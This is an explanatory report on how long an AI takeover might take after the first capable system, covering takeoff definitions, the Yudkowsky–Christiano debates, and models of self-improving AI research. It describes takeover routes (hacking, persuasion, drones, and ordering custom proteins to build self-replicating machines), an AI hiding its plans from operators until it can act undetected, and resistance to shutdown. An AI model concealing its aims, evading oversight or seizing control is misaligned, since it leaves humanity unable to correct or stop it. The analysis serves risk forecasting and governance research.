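# How Fast an AI Takeover Could Happen: Days, Months or Years After the First Capable System

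## What is being timed

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems come to decide what happens in the world and people lose the power to stop them. Researchers disagree widely about how likely this is and about how long it would take once a capable enough system existed, with some picturing days and others decades. The length matters for nearly everything people might do about the risk. A government with ten years can notice a problem, debate it, pass a law and later correct the law, but in ten days it can do little more than carry out plans it already has.

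Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, defined takeover in the first of three Hinton Lectures in November 2026. He described a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" as people do today, and anyone who wanted to stop them, including the US president, would have about as much chance as a private citizen has against the US military. The definition doesn't specify how the systems gained control or whether anybody dies. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he regards even a bloodless takeover as the end of human self-determination. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), a press report of the second lecture, describes takeover more narrowly, as AI having overpowered governments. Christiano's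 wider definition, which this report uses, also covers a government that gradually handed its decisions to AI and could no longer take them back.

### Starts and ends

"How long would a takeover take?" has no answer until somebody names a start and an end. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, listed in November 2026 the events that people have in mind when they talk about the time remaining:

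- the development of an AI system with some particular capability
- an impact in the physical world
- the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change how things turn out
- the moment when AI has taken over AI research and people are out of the loop
- a visible takeover, with AI plainly in charge
- the death of every human being

Mowshowitz counts each of these from today. To measure how long a takeover takes, one has to pick two of them, or two others like them, and count the time between them.

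Most proposed starting points are levels of AI ability. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defined a series of increasing levels in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace the whole coding staff of a project that is building advanced AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Do all of AI research and development, so that human researchers become obsolete |
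| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Beat the project's best human researcher by twice the margin by which that person beats the median researcher |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial Superintelligence | Beat the best humans by twice the margin by which they beat the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

A forecaster who starts the clock at the Automated Coder will report a longer interval than one who starts it at the Superhuman AI Researcher, even if both expect the same events. "Human-level AI", the traditional start, is looser than any of these. Tom Davidson, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, defined it by output, requiring each pass through the network to yield as much useful work as a tenth of a second of a human expert's thought. Davidson excludes expert-quality work that many weaker AIs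 produce by thinking together for longer, so on this definition teams of weaker systems could already be doing experts' jobs before the clock starts. Ajeya Cotra, also in Planned Obsolescence, observed that people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities) within a year or two often mean something rather mild by it. They then appear to expect a long interval between AGI and superintelligence, but part of that interval comes from starting the clock early.

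The most important starting point for timing a takeover is the arrival of the first AI able to do most of the work that counts towards gaining power, called "the first system" below. There is no agreed test for it, and different authors set the threshold at different levels of capability.

The end points differ in kind as well as in date. Superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task, is a level of ability. An AI could reach it while still running in a data centre where its operators could switch it off. A decisive strategic advantage is a position of power in which one actor, whether a country, a company or an AI, has a large enough lead to impose its will on all the others. The actor may hold that advantage for some time before using it. Visible takeover comes later still, and human extinction might follow soon after, years later, or never.

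The point of no return is harder to place. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that this is the date to plan around, because after it people who want to reduce the risk can no longer do so. He gave three cases. In the first, a laboratory has safely confined a superhuman system, but nobody knows how to give it safe goals, rivals are about to build and release their own, and there is no time to talk them out of it. The takeover may still take years, but nobody's choices can change the outcome. In the second, narrow, fairly weak AIs earn so much money across the economy that opposition to slowing down becomes too strong to overcome. In the third, AI persuasion tools damage public debate so badly that no company or government will take the danger seriously, even though AI is not yet good at much else.

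In the persuasion case, the point of no return comes before the first capable system, so the interval from the system to that point would be negative. Anyone who waited for powerful AI to arrive before acting would be too late. Kokotajlo also allowed that influence might be lost gradually over several years, not on any single day. Mowshowitz grants this but still finds it useful to speak of a point, which seems right as long as nobody expects to observe it. Unlike a visible takeover, the point of no return may pass without anyone noticing.

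Vagueness about the end point confuses even specialists. When Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wrote in November 2026 of a fear that humanity might lose control of its future within months, Mowshowitz recorded the puzzled replies. One reader asked whether this meant something concrete, such as AI that would stop people from shutting it down. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon said that some people use "no longer in control" as a euphemism for extinction, while others use it for something as mild as gradual disempowerment.

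### Three speeds of takeoff

The usual word for the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it is takeoff. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it a standard set of speeds in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As Matthew Barnett (2020) explained in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Bostrom measures in ordinary clock time, from a system at about human level to one with "strong" superintelligence, which means an intelligence vastly greater than that of all present-day humanity combined. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days. A moderate one lasts months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. (Weeks fall between fast and moderate.)

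Bostrom chose these classes because people could respond differently in each. In a slow takeoff, governments and other institutions have time to react, and developers can test each somewhat stronger system before going further. In a fast one, they don't have that time, and what happens inside a single project may determine the outcome. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, lists his milestones along the way. Human level is followed by the "crossover", where the system's own work becomes the main source of its further improvement. A single system then becomes as capable as the whole of human civilisation, and strong superintelligence follows.

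All of these measure how clever the machine is. Other writers use the same term but time AI's effect on the world. AI Impacts, a research group, describes takeoff as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one, and notes that the criteria for deciding when this has happened are generally ambiguous. Cotra prefers to track physical technology by how many years of progress the world makes in each calendar year, where a year of progress is the average for the past twenty years in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. On some views of takeoff, this measure would barely change while AI was becoming superintelligent, and would then jump by centuries.

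Under Christiano's older definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. This specifies an order of events but no duration. It can also fail to track progress in the technology, as *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out, because AI may grow for a long time while it is still too small a part of the economy to noticeably affect total output. Suppose AI starts at 1% of world output and grows at a constant rate, while everything else grows by 3% a year. By Christiano's test, the takeoff is slow if AI output triples every year and fast if it quadruples.

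### Arrival date, length and smoothness

Public forecasts often combine the date on which the first capable system arrives with the length of the interval after it, though the two are separate quantities. Christiano's warning of a high risk of takeover "within the next three years" counts from November 2026, so it covers both the wait for the first system and whatever follows. Those three years could consist of a long wait and a quick takeover or a short wait and a slow one. Cotra suspects that most of the remaining disagreement about AI risk is about how quickly AGI would change the physical world. Many people who are relaxed about the danger now expect AGI soon but expect these changes to be slow, while those who are alarmed expect them within a few years or less.

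A third quantity, whether AI improves smoothly or in sudden jumps, gets confused with the other two because of the word "slow". *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* describes how its writer long thought "slow takeoff" meant one that takes more calendar time, when many people were using it to mean a smooth one. A smooth takeoff may well be shorter. If AI improves gradually, each somewhat better version can help build the next, whereas a late, sudden breakthrough leaves little time for such help beforehand.

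Smooth progress can still be fast. Scott Alexander, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compared it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away. Davidson explained how this could happen with AI. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained a model already has enough chips to run a great many copies. Davidson estimated that OpenAI could run GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, on about 300,000 tasks at once. If a later model matched a human AI researcher, the company would quickly gain a huge number of researchers, and progress would speed up without any sudden jump in the models' ability.

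The three quantities can occur in any combination. A commenter on the "terrible term" post imagined that AI reaches superintelligence only through larger training runs, that this takes an immense amount of computation, and that the first transformative AI takes nearly a third as much. The first system would then arrive late, the interval after it would last about a year, and progress would be smooth throughout. Whether large jumps are likely is a separate dispute, and the answer does not settle whether one project will get far ahead of the others. The wiki table *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* lists both Christiano and Kokotajlo as expecting rapid self-improvement without a jump, but only Kokotajlo as expecting one project to get massively ahead.

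Several people in that discussion wanted to drop adjectives like "slow", which can mean more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another. They proposed naming a start and an end, then giving the length of time between them, as in "a months-long takeoff".

### Stages and clocks

Up to three kinds of work lie between the first capable system and takeover. One is making better AI. If AI systems do the research themselves, progress may accelerate through better software alone, on a roughly fixed stock of chips. This is called a software intelligence explosion. Its pace depends on the generation time, which is how long an AI takes to help build its better successor, and on the returns to research effort, written *r*. If *r* is above 1, automated research speeds up with each generation. Progress slows if *r* is below 1, because ideas get harder to find faster than the improving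 AI can make up for.

Another kind of work is gaining physical means, such as robots, factories, laboratories, power supplies and weapons. Alexander imagined a traveller who brings the plans of a stealth bomber to ancient Rome. Even with a perfect understanding of the design and the Romans' eager help, the traveller would need centuries to build up the production of coal, oil, steel, aluminium, plastics and microchips, one after another. The counterargument is that something much cleverer than people might skip some of these steps, for example by refitting existing machinery or engineering micro-organisms to do the building. Alexander concludes that people are not clever enough to judge which steps such a mind could skip. That is a fair point, but evidence about how long particular steps take today is still relevant.

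The remaining kind is taking control, which means overcoming the people and institutions that would resist. Christiano's second lecture covers the advantages an AI might have in doing this, including hacking, political persuasion, drones and new weapons. Only some of these require new industry.

How long all this work takes matters relative to two other periods, the lead and the response time. The lead is how far, in calendar time, the first system is ahead of its nearest rival. In Cotra's example, a six-month lead probably gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage if it turns into a lead of centuries in weapons technology, but probably not if six months of AI progress produces only slightly better weapons. The response time is how long companies and governments need to notice a danger, decide and act. One commenter on the "terrible term" post cares most about the time between senior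 officials realizing what is coming and AI systems becoming able to take over if they wanted to, because government action that matters has to happen in that period. Christiano doubts that today's institutions would use it well. According to Mowshowitz's notes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano thinks that developers could lose control partway through an intelligence explosion, and that risk assessment and governance are probably too immature to notice in time.

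Suppose, using invented numbers, that a first system needs 4 months to produce much better AI, new robot factories take 24 months, and seizing control takes 3 months. If the stages happen one after another, they take 31 months. But factory construction and much of the preparation for seizing control can begin on the first day, during the research. The total then falls to 24 months, or 27 if the seizure has to wait for the last robot. Overlap cannot bring the total below 24 months if the factories are necessary. Cutting the research from 4 months to 4 days would make no difference unless the better AI also built factories faster.

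Now suppose existing machines and hired human workers are enough, so the factory stage is unnecessary. The total is then seven months if the stages run in sequence, or four if they overlap completely. If the first system is already good enough to act without a successor, the total is three months. The total cannot be shorter than the slowest necessary stage, counting only the work left when timing starts, so robots that ordinary companies have already built by then shorten the wait.

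Suppose the nearest rival is six months behind, and governments need twelve months to get from the first clear warning to effective action. A takeover by the four-month route would be complete before the rival had its own system or governments could act. On the twenty-four-month route, the rival would have its own system for the last eighteen months, and governments could act in time if the warning came in the first year. If the AI hid its preparations until the fifteenth month, governments would have only nine months left, which is too little time.

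## Arguments for a takeover within days or weeks

The idea behind the shortest estimates comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. His reasoning doesn't establish how long the explosion would last, because each redesign might take an afternoon or ten years.

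The timescale of days or weeks came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2008 he debated the economist Robin Hanson in a long series of blog posts, later published as a book. Yudkowsky expected AI to "go FOOM", by which he meant a fast, local jump in ability. In the definition that *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reproduces, "fast" means weeks or hours, and the resulting AI can quickly produce technology that people would need decades to develop. "Local" means that the jump happens inside one project and leaves everybody else behind.

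Yudkowsky didn't claim to be able to calculate how fast this would happen. In *Hard Takeoff*, one of his posts from the debate, he wrote that no mathematics could predict the course of such a jump, because self-improvement would magnify every small bottleneck and lucky insight. A reader objected that somebody who cannot predict the course cannot call a gentle rise unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that a gentle rise needs returns to diminish at almost exactly the right rate, and one can judge that to be unlikely without knowing what the actual rate will be. This is a fair argument against expecting slow, steady growth, but it doesn't help anyone choose between an hour and six months. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) wrote that the time from the start of sustained self-improvement to superintelligence "might be months or years, or days or seconds".

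Anyone making the case for a takeover within days or weeks has to show that no step would be slow. Yudkowsky and others have argued that an AI would not have to wait for gradual research, new computers, human-speed thinking, long practice or new factories.

### A sudden threshold

The best-known evidence for a jump in ability is the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference in performance comes from better "algorithms", or ways of processing information. Evolution made the change in about five million years, and there is no sign that each further gain took longer than the last. Brains also kept growing, and the human brain now uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so extra brain tissue must have remained useful enough to justify the energy it used as the algorithms improved. If a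 modest change in design separates an animal that uses sticks from one that lands on the Moon, AI might also go from unimpressive to dangerous in one step. People would then have no long period in which to learn from nearly dangerous systems.

Yudkowsky himself raises the objection that much of humans' advantage may come from pooling knowledge through speech, writing and large numbers, which a species can start doing only once. He doubts that a species as young as ours has already exhausted such gains, but he admits that growth records can hardly settle the matter.

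Christiano made a different objection in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff speeds". Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill at technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at it went unused for a long time. AI developers look for such changes. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Alexander, 2022) compares evolution to a company that designs excellent products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales leap, but only because the company had neglected something obvious. In a long written exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky replied that the chimpanzee case still proves that some small design changes bring very broad abilities. This is true, but it shows only that a jump is possible, not how often well-funded developers would overlook such a change.

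The comparison with human evolution gives anything from about half a day to a year, depending on which stretch of prehistory one picks, so it can't be used to predict timing. Alexander compares the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans with 500 million years of animal evolution, and finds that the same share of AI's history since 1955 is about one year. Yudkowsky prefers to use the last 10,000 years, in which people went from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being able to build AI. On Alexander's scale, that is about twelve hours.

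Another of Yudkowsky's illustrations is more useful for thinking about time. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear reaction, in a pile of uranium and graphite. Its growth depended on the multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. At a factor of 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes, and the team shut it down after 28 minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late. Yudkowsky notes that if the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had reached the same factor on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

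A process that changes smoothly can still go from controllable to explosive within a tiny range, and a small delayed part can slow the whole process. For an AI, that delay might be the wait for chip factories or laboratory results. Yudkowsky doesn't offer the nuclear pile as proof that AI behaves this way, and Alexander doubts that the comparison fits. Intelligence has no counterpart to the pile's loss of neutrons, so any AI that can keep improving itself is already past the threshold. How fast it improves then depends on *r*, the returns to research effort.

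### One project or many

Hanson expected AI to advance much as technology did in the Industrial Revolution, when many people improved many technologies and each invention helped with the next, rather than through a single project making the decisive improvements alone. Yudkowsky uses China to illustrate how knowledge spreads. Its economy was growing by about 8% a year, against Australia's 3%, because it could easily import what others had already worked out. If AI developers buy, sell and copy improvements in the same way, they all advance together, and most of each AI's progress comes from the others. Hanson still forecast very fast growth, with the world economy doubling in somewhere between a month and a year. An economist at Econlib (2013) agreed with him that superintelligence would come gradually and in many places, if it came at all.

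Yudkowsky's answer depends on how quickly an improvement produces a benefit. If the benefit comes within five seconds, no rival is likely to find the same improvement in that time, and the owner gains more by using it than by selling it. Even a seven-day lead could then become impossible to close. But this answer assumes the very high returns that the rest of the argument is supposed to establish.

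Yudkowsky conceded to Hanson that open-source chess programs had progressed faster by sharing improvements, and that an intelligence explosion spread across many AIs was "not completely unthinkable". He also pointed out that people might fare no better in that case, since AIs could trade improvements that nobody can install in a human brain. If Hanson's objection is correct, a takeover would be slower and have no single winner, but people could still lose control.

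### Spare computers and fast thought

Once a capable program exists, copying it takes little time. In the chapter of *Superintelligence* on the speed of takeoff, Bostrom used "hardware overhang" to mean that the world already has far more computing power than the first human-level program needs. The overhang would be largest if software were the hard part, because chips would keep improving while programmers struggled. A great many copies of the program could then run as soon as it was finished. If the breakthrough came early, there would be less spare computing power, and further growth would have to wait for better chips.

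Yudkowsky also points out that an improvement of 0.1% every hour, if sustained for a year, multiplies to more than 6,000-fold, far more than a project that returns a hundredfold after twelve months. An AI with both options would therefore rewrite its own code and rent or steal existing machines long before it ordered a new chip factory. But that rate may not last, since easy improvements to code may run out within days.

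The first system might also need much of the available hardware to run. Yudkowsky couldn't rule this out, although he expected an inefficient first program to have more to gain from better code. Davidson's figure for GPT-4 suggests that a developer could run plenty of copies. How much they would achieve together is less clear. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a "World Team" in which about 5,000 people voted on a typical move. Yudkowsky blames the team's loss on the way human groups combine their efforts, and expects AI copies to do better because they could share their thoughts directly. Even so, some discoveries can only be made after others, however many researchers are available.

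Fast thinking would shorten that wait. Human neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while an ordinary processor in 2013 could carry out about a billion steps a second, one after another. Yudkowsky imagined minds a million times as fast as human ones, which would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. If a government took three weeks to react, such a mind would have had nearly 60,000 years to think.

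But astronomers who thought faster would still have to wait for telescope time. Yudkowsky accepts this for astronomy and particle physics, but observes that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that their work is limited more by researchers' time than by equipment. An AI could also work on whatever was slowing it down, such as slow instruments. He concedes that building better instruments takes much longer than rewriting code, and that this delay might prevent a jump within days. He also expected better ways of thinking to matter more than speed in causing an intelligence explosion.

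### Learning Go in a day

In "AGI Ruin", a 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky points to DeepMind's program AlphaZero. It surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself, without studying any human games. A related argument concerns AlphaGo, the earlier DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. According to a post preserved in *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff*, AIs were roughly as good as the best human players for only "a week in late January". If an AI could learn research, hacking or persuasion at that rate, people would have almost no time with a system near their own level.

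The day, however, covered only the training run, and DeepMind had spent years developing the methods behind it. Go is also unusually easy to practise. It has fixed rules, both players see the whole board, and every game has a clear winner, so a program can play huge numbers of games against itself and learn from the results. An AI can't find out whether a new drug works that way. Mathematics and some programming are closer to Go because a computer can check the answers, so very fast learning seems more plausible there than in biology or politics.

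Christiano thinks that a lack of earlier investment explains much of the jump. In the 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, he said that individual programmers had written the best Go programs until a large laboratory took an interest, and that even then the jump was equal to something like a few years of progress. He expected fewer such jumps in an industry that had already spent trillions of dollars on research. Yudkowsky replied that important inventions, such as the Wright brothers' aeroplane, often come from a part of a large field in which few people have invested.

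### A physical route without factories

A superintelligent program in a data centre would still need a way to affect the physical world. In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that learns to predict the shapes of proteins, orders custom proteins from commercial laboratories and uses them to make microscopic machines, which then build better machines. Some suppliers already promised delivery within three days. "AGI Ruin" describes a similar scenario, in which a person does the manual work without knowing its purpose and the finished machines attack people everywhere at once. Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound, since a cleverer AI might find a faster method. The route would save years because the AI would use existing businesses and the machines would multiply by themselves.

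All this requires the AI to design working machinery with few experiments, which critics who focus on engineering think would take years. One of the steps has since been achieved. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins with high accuracy, but no self-copying machines followed. This doesn't refute the scenario, because predicting the shapes of natural proteins is much easier than designing new machinery, and AlphaFold 2 is a specialised program that doesn't make plans. But Yudkowsky had expected this ability to come from an AI in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and ordinary researchers developed it first. He sees AlphaFold 2 as evidence for his view because it was a leap that shocked specialists.

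In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat the outcome as easier to predict than the route. Similarly, one can expect a strong chess program to beat an amateur without knowing which moves it will play. This is a reasonable argument that superintelligence is dangerous, but it can't support an estimate in days, because a takeover's length depends on the route.

### Weaker versions first

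Christiano has a more general objection to the short window. He argues that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that already changes the world. He told Yudkowsky that if some system could take off in a day, an earlier one could have taken off in a month, and would have done so first. He expected AI's contribution to research to overtake people's while AI's impact was taking about a year to double, not a few weeks. The next doublings might take six months and then three.

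Even on this gradual account, doublings eventually take only days. If the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the sixth takes about eleven days. Christiano and Yudkowsky could agree on that and still disagree about whether nearly two years of obvious upheaval would come first.

"Slow takeoff" is also a poor name for Christiano's view. He argued in "Takeoff speeds" that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, and sooner, because weaker systems transform the economy before superintelligence exists. A commenter on *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* recalled Christiano describing it as the Industrial Revolution at a hundred times the speed, which would take eighteen months if the original took 150 years. Another commenter thought he had more like five to ten years in mind. Yudkowsky objected to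 "sooner" because people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence to arrive later, so the large changes might also be further from today.

In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky said he expected the world economy to keep growing by about 5% a year until everybody suddenly died. He gave two reasons why weaker systems might have little visible effect. The first was that regulation delays useful products, so a company might have the technology for a fully self-driving car and the world might end before officials approved it. The second was that an AI might wait until it could act undetected. An AI that could hide 95% of its plans from its operators would do nothing suspicious, but one that was certain of hiding everything, and would therefore act, might arrive only two hours later. A small gain in ability would then produce a large change in behaviour. The second reason seems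 better to me because it doesn't require any jump in the technology.

Neither man persuaded the other, but each conceded something. Christiano accepted that a very sudden takeoff was likely if people could not or would not use AI for AI research and then one day started. He would also move towards Yudkowsky's view if investment rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year. According to Alexander, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance even though he was the leading defender of gradual progress.

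Yudkowsky admitted that he had misjudged the years from 2015 to 2020, which brought sharper jumps than he had expected. He accepted that AI might enrich many industries before it became dangerous, and said that growth of 10% in a year, clearly due to AI, would fit Christiano's forecast much better than his own. But he could name hardly any event before the end of the world that would support his view. Christiano complained, with some justice, that Yudkowsky therefore shouldn't claim credit for successful predictions.

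### The record up to 2026

One disagreement did concern something observable. Christiano expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and eventually trillions of dollars of investment in AI. Yudkowsky called investment on that scale "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. By 2026, after years of steadily more useful assistants, AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies, and technology firms were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. Christiano plainly predicted the lead-up to superhuman AI better. This is strong evidence against a version of the threshold argument in which AI remains a curiosity until it becomes superhuman.

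AI progress has not always matched Christiano's expectations. After their exchange, he and Yudkowsky found a question to bet on, and Yudkowsky gave AI a somewhat better chance than Christiano did of winning the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal results in July 2025. Alexander had suggested in advance that such a result should move people a little towards Yudkowsky's view. It was at least evidence that gradual progress can be faster than gradualists expect.

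None of this tests what happens once AI can do the research without people. Alexander imagines an AI whose intelligence, on some suitable scale, triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, the result is a paper in a minor journal. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society, though it is still growing at the same rate. No one could predict the effects of that last step from records of the earlier years. Those records also couldn't rule out that the rate itself would increase once AI took over its own improvement, or show whether an AI had begun to hide its abilities.

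## How fast AI could improve itself

Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that no mathematics could predict the course of self-improvement. Researchers have since tried to estimate at least its pace, with an equation economists devised to explain how research drives economic growth. Their estimates range from months to decades, largely because nobody knows the value of *r*, the returns to research effort.

### The loop and its equation

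In a software intelligence explosion, better AI software would provide a larger and more skilled research workforce on the same chips, and that workforce would improve the software further. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) focuses on software because a company can deploy better software almost immediately, while better chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

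The workforce of AI researchers would be large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that would take a person a working day. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could match the daily output of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues think the true figure could be ten times lower or higher. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than today's models. By comparison, the leading companies employ thousands of human researchers.

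To get from a workforce to a speed, one needs a measure of progress. Let *A* stand for the quality of AI software. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give an example: if AI developers in 2025 need a third of the computing power that they needed in 2024 to train an equally good model, *A* has tripled. Let *E* stand for the amount of research labour. The economists' equation is then

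dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left-hand side is the speed at which the software improves. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they are only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, a workforce of the same size improves the software at half the previous percentage rate once *A* has doubled. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) mentions two easy gains that AI developers have already used up: removing duplicated text from their training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data.

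Now suppose that AI does all the research. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β)

where c is a constant. Each doubling of *A* now has two opposite effects on the percentage rate of improvement. The doubled workforce multiplies the rate by 2^λ, and the growing scarcity of ideas divides it by 2^β. Progress therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, which is the same as saying that *r* = λ/β is above 1. If *r* is exactly 1, the two effects cancel out and each doubling takes as long as the one before. If *r* is below 1, the software still improves, but every doubling takes longer than the last.

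One can also read *r* as the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling the effort quadruples the quality.

### Seventeen months or nine years

Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* for three branches of AI, using the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. Their central estimates lie between about 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold, but the uncertainty in each estimate is much larger than the differences between them. By their calculation, each 90% credible interval has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, from 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and from 1.07 to 3.21 for language models.

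Chan and colleagues averaged the central estimates for the three fields and got λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes *r* about 1.39. The exponents differ by 0.39, so each doubling of *A* multiplies the rate of improvement by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before. They assumed the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone currently take to double training efficiency.

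At that rate, the second doubling takes about 3.4 months, the third about 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks. All nine doublings take about 17 months and make the software 512 times as good. By then, a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

The result depends heavily on *r*. Chan and colleagues calculated only the third row of the table below. The other rows are new calculations using their formula, with β kept at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

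| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 123% | about 9 years |
| 1.0 | 100% | about 3 years 4 months |
| 1.39 | 76% | about 17 months |
| 3.2 | 21% | under 6 months |

An *r* of 0.7 is within Ho and Whitfill's interval for reinforcement learning, and an *r* of 3.2 is just within their interval for language models. The published evidence is therefore compatible with both an explosion that is over in half a year and a gradual slowdown that lasts most of a decade.

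The 17-month figure also depends on a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Ho and Whitfill call this unrealistic, but they hope that the ratio λ/β is more reliable than either number alone. However, the timing depends on the difference between the two exponents as well as on their ratio. If *r* stays at 1.39 and λ is lowered to a more believable 1, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 23 months instead of 17.

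The calculation may have a larger error in the opposite direction. It assumes the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is the present pace of a few thousand people with growing help from AI. It leaves out the jump in pace that might come on the first day if millions of AI researchers replaced them.

Counting papers is also a crude way to measure research effort. For example, a count of language papers misses the computer vision research that largely produced "residual connections", a way of passing information around a layer of the network that language models commonly use. Ho and Whitfill suspect that a wider count, including universities, would show research effort growing more slowly, which would raise *r*. But AI companies were buying enormous numbers of chips during the years these estimates cover. Chan and colleagues point out that some software improvements, including the transformer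 (the network design behind modern language models), bring large gains only in large training runs. Part of the apparent software progress may therefore be due to the chips, and *r* would be lower with a fixed stock of chips.

Economists have tested the equation mainly on economies where research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but in a software explosion the research workforce might grow a hundredfold within months or years. According to the equation, enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. This is absurd, because some experiments need the results of earlier ones.

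### Experiments need chips

AI researchers test their ideas by training and running models, which uses the same chips that AI workers would need. If the number of chips stays fixed, each worker in a larger workforce can run fewer experiments. The main dispute about a software explosion is to what extent more thinking can make up for fewer experiments.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace the other. If it is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress, just as extra cooks add little once the only oven is full. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, found that in this case adding AI researchers eventually stops helping, and an explosion can happen only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. They consider that implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion by themselves.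 If the elasticity is above 1, one input can largely replace the other, and they found that an explosion depends on λ and β much as before.

One study estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their research spending rose, as one would expect if chips can replace people. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, well above 1.

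Whitfill and Wu then repeated the analysis on the assumption that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. Because those models were growing so quickly, the cost of such an experiment rose relative to that of a researcher. The companies still devoted a rising share of their money to computing, which suggests they couldn't do without the experiments. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments, so a lack of chips would prevent a software explosion.

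The data cannot settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct record of how much computing power went into research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, a ratio based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this could badly distort the second result, because it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. I therefore give the estimate near zero little weight, although the concern behind it is serious.

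Small experiments might get around the limit on computing power. If a test at a thousandth of full size gives reliable answers, a company can run a thousand of them with the computing power of one full-size test. Researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones. But a one-off gain of this kind doesn't remove the limit, because AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests as the software advanced. General gains in efficiency don't help either if experiments must match the largest models in scale, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and full training runs by the same factor.

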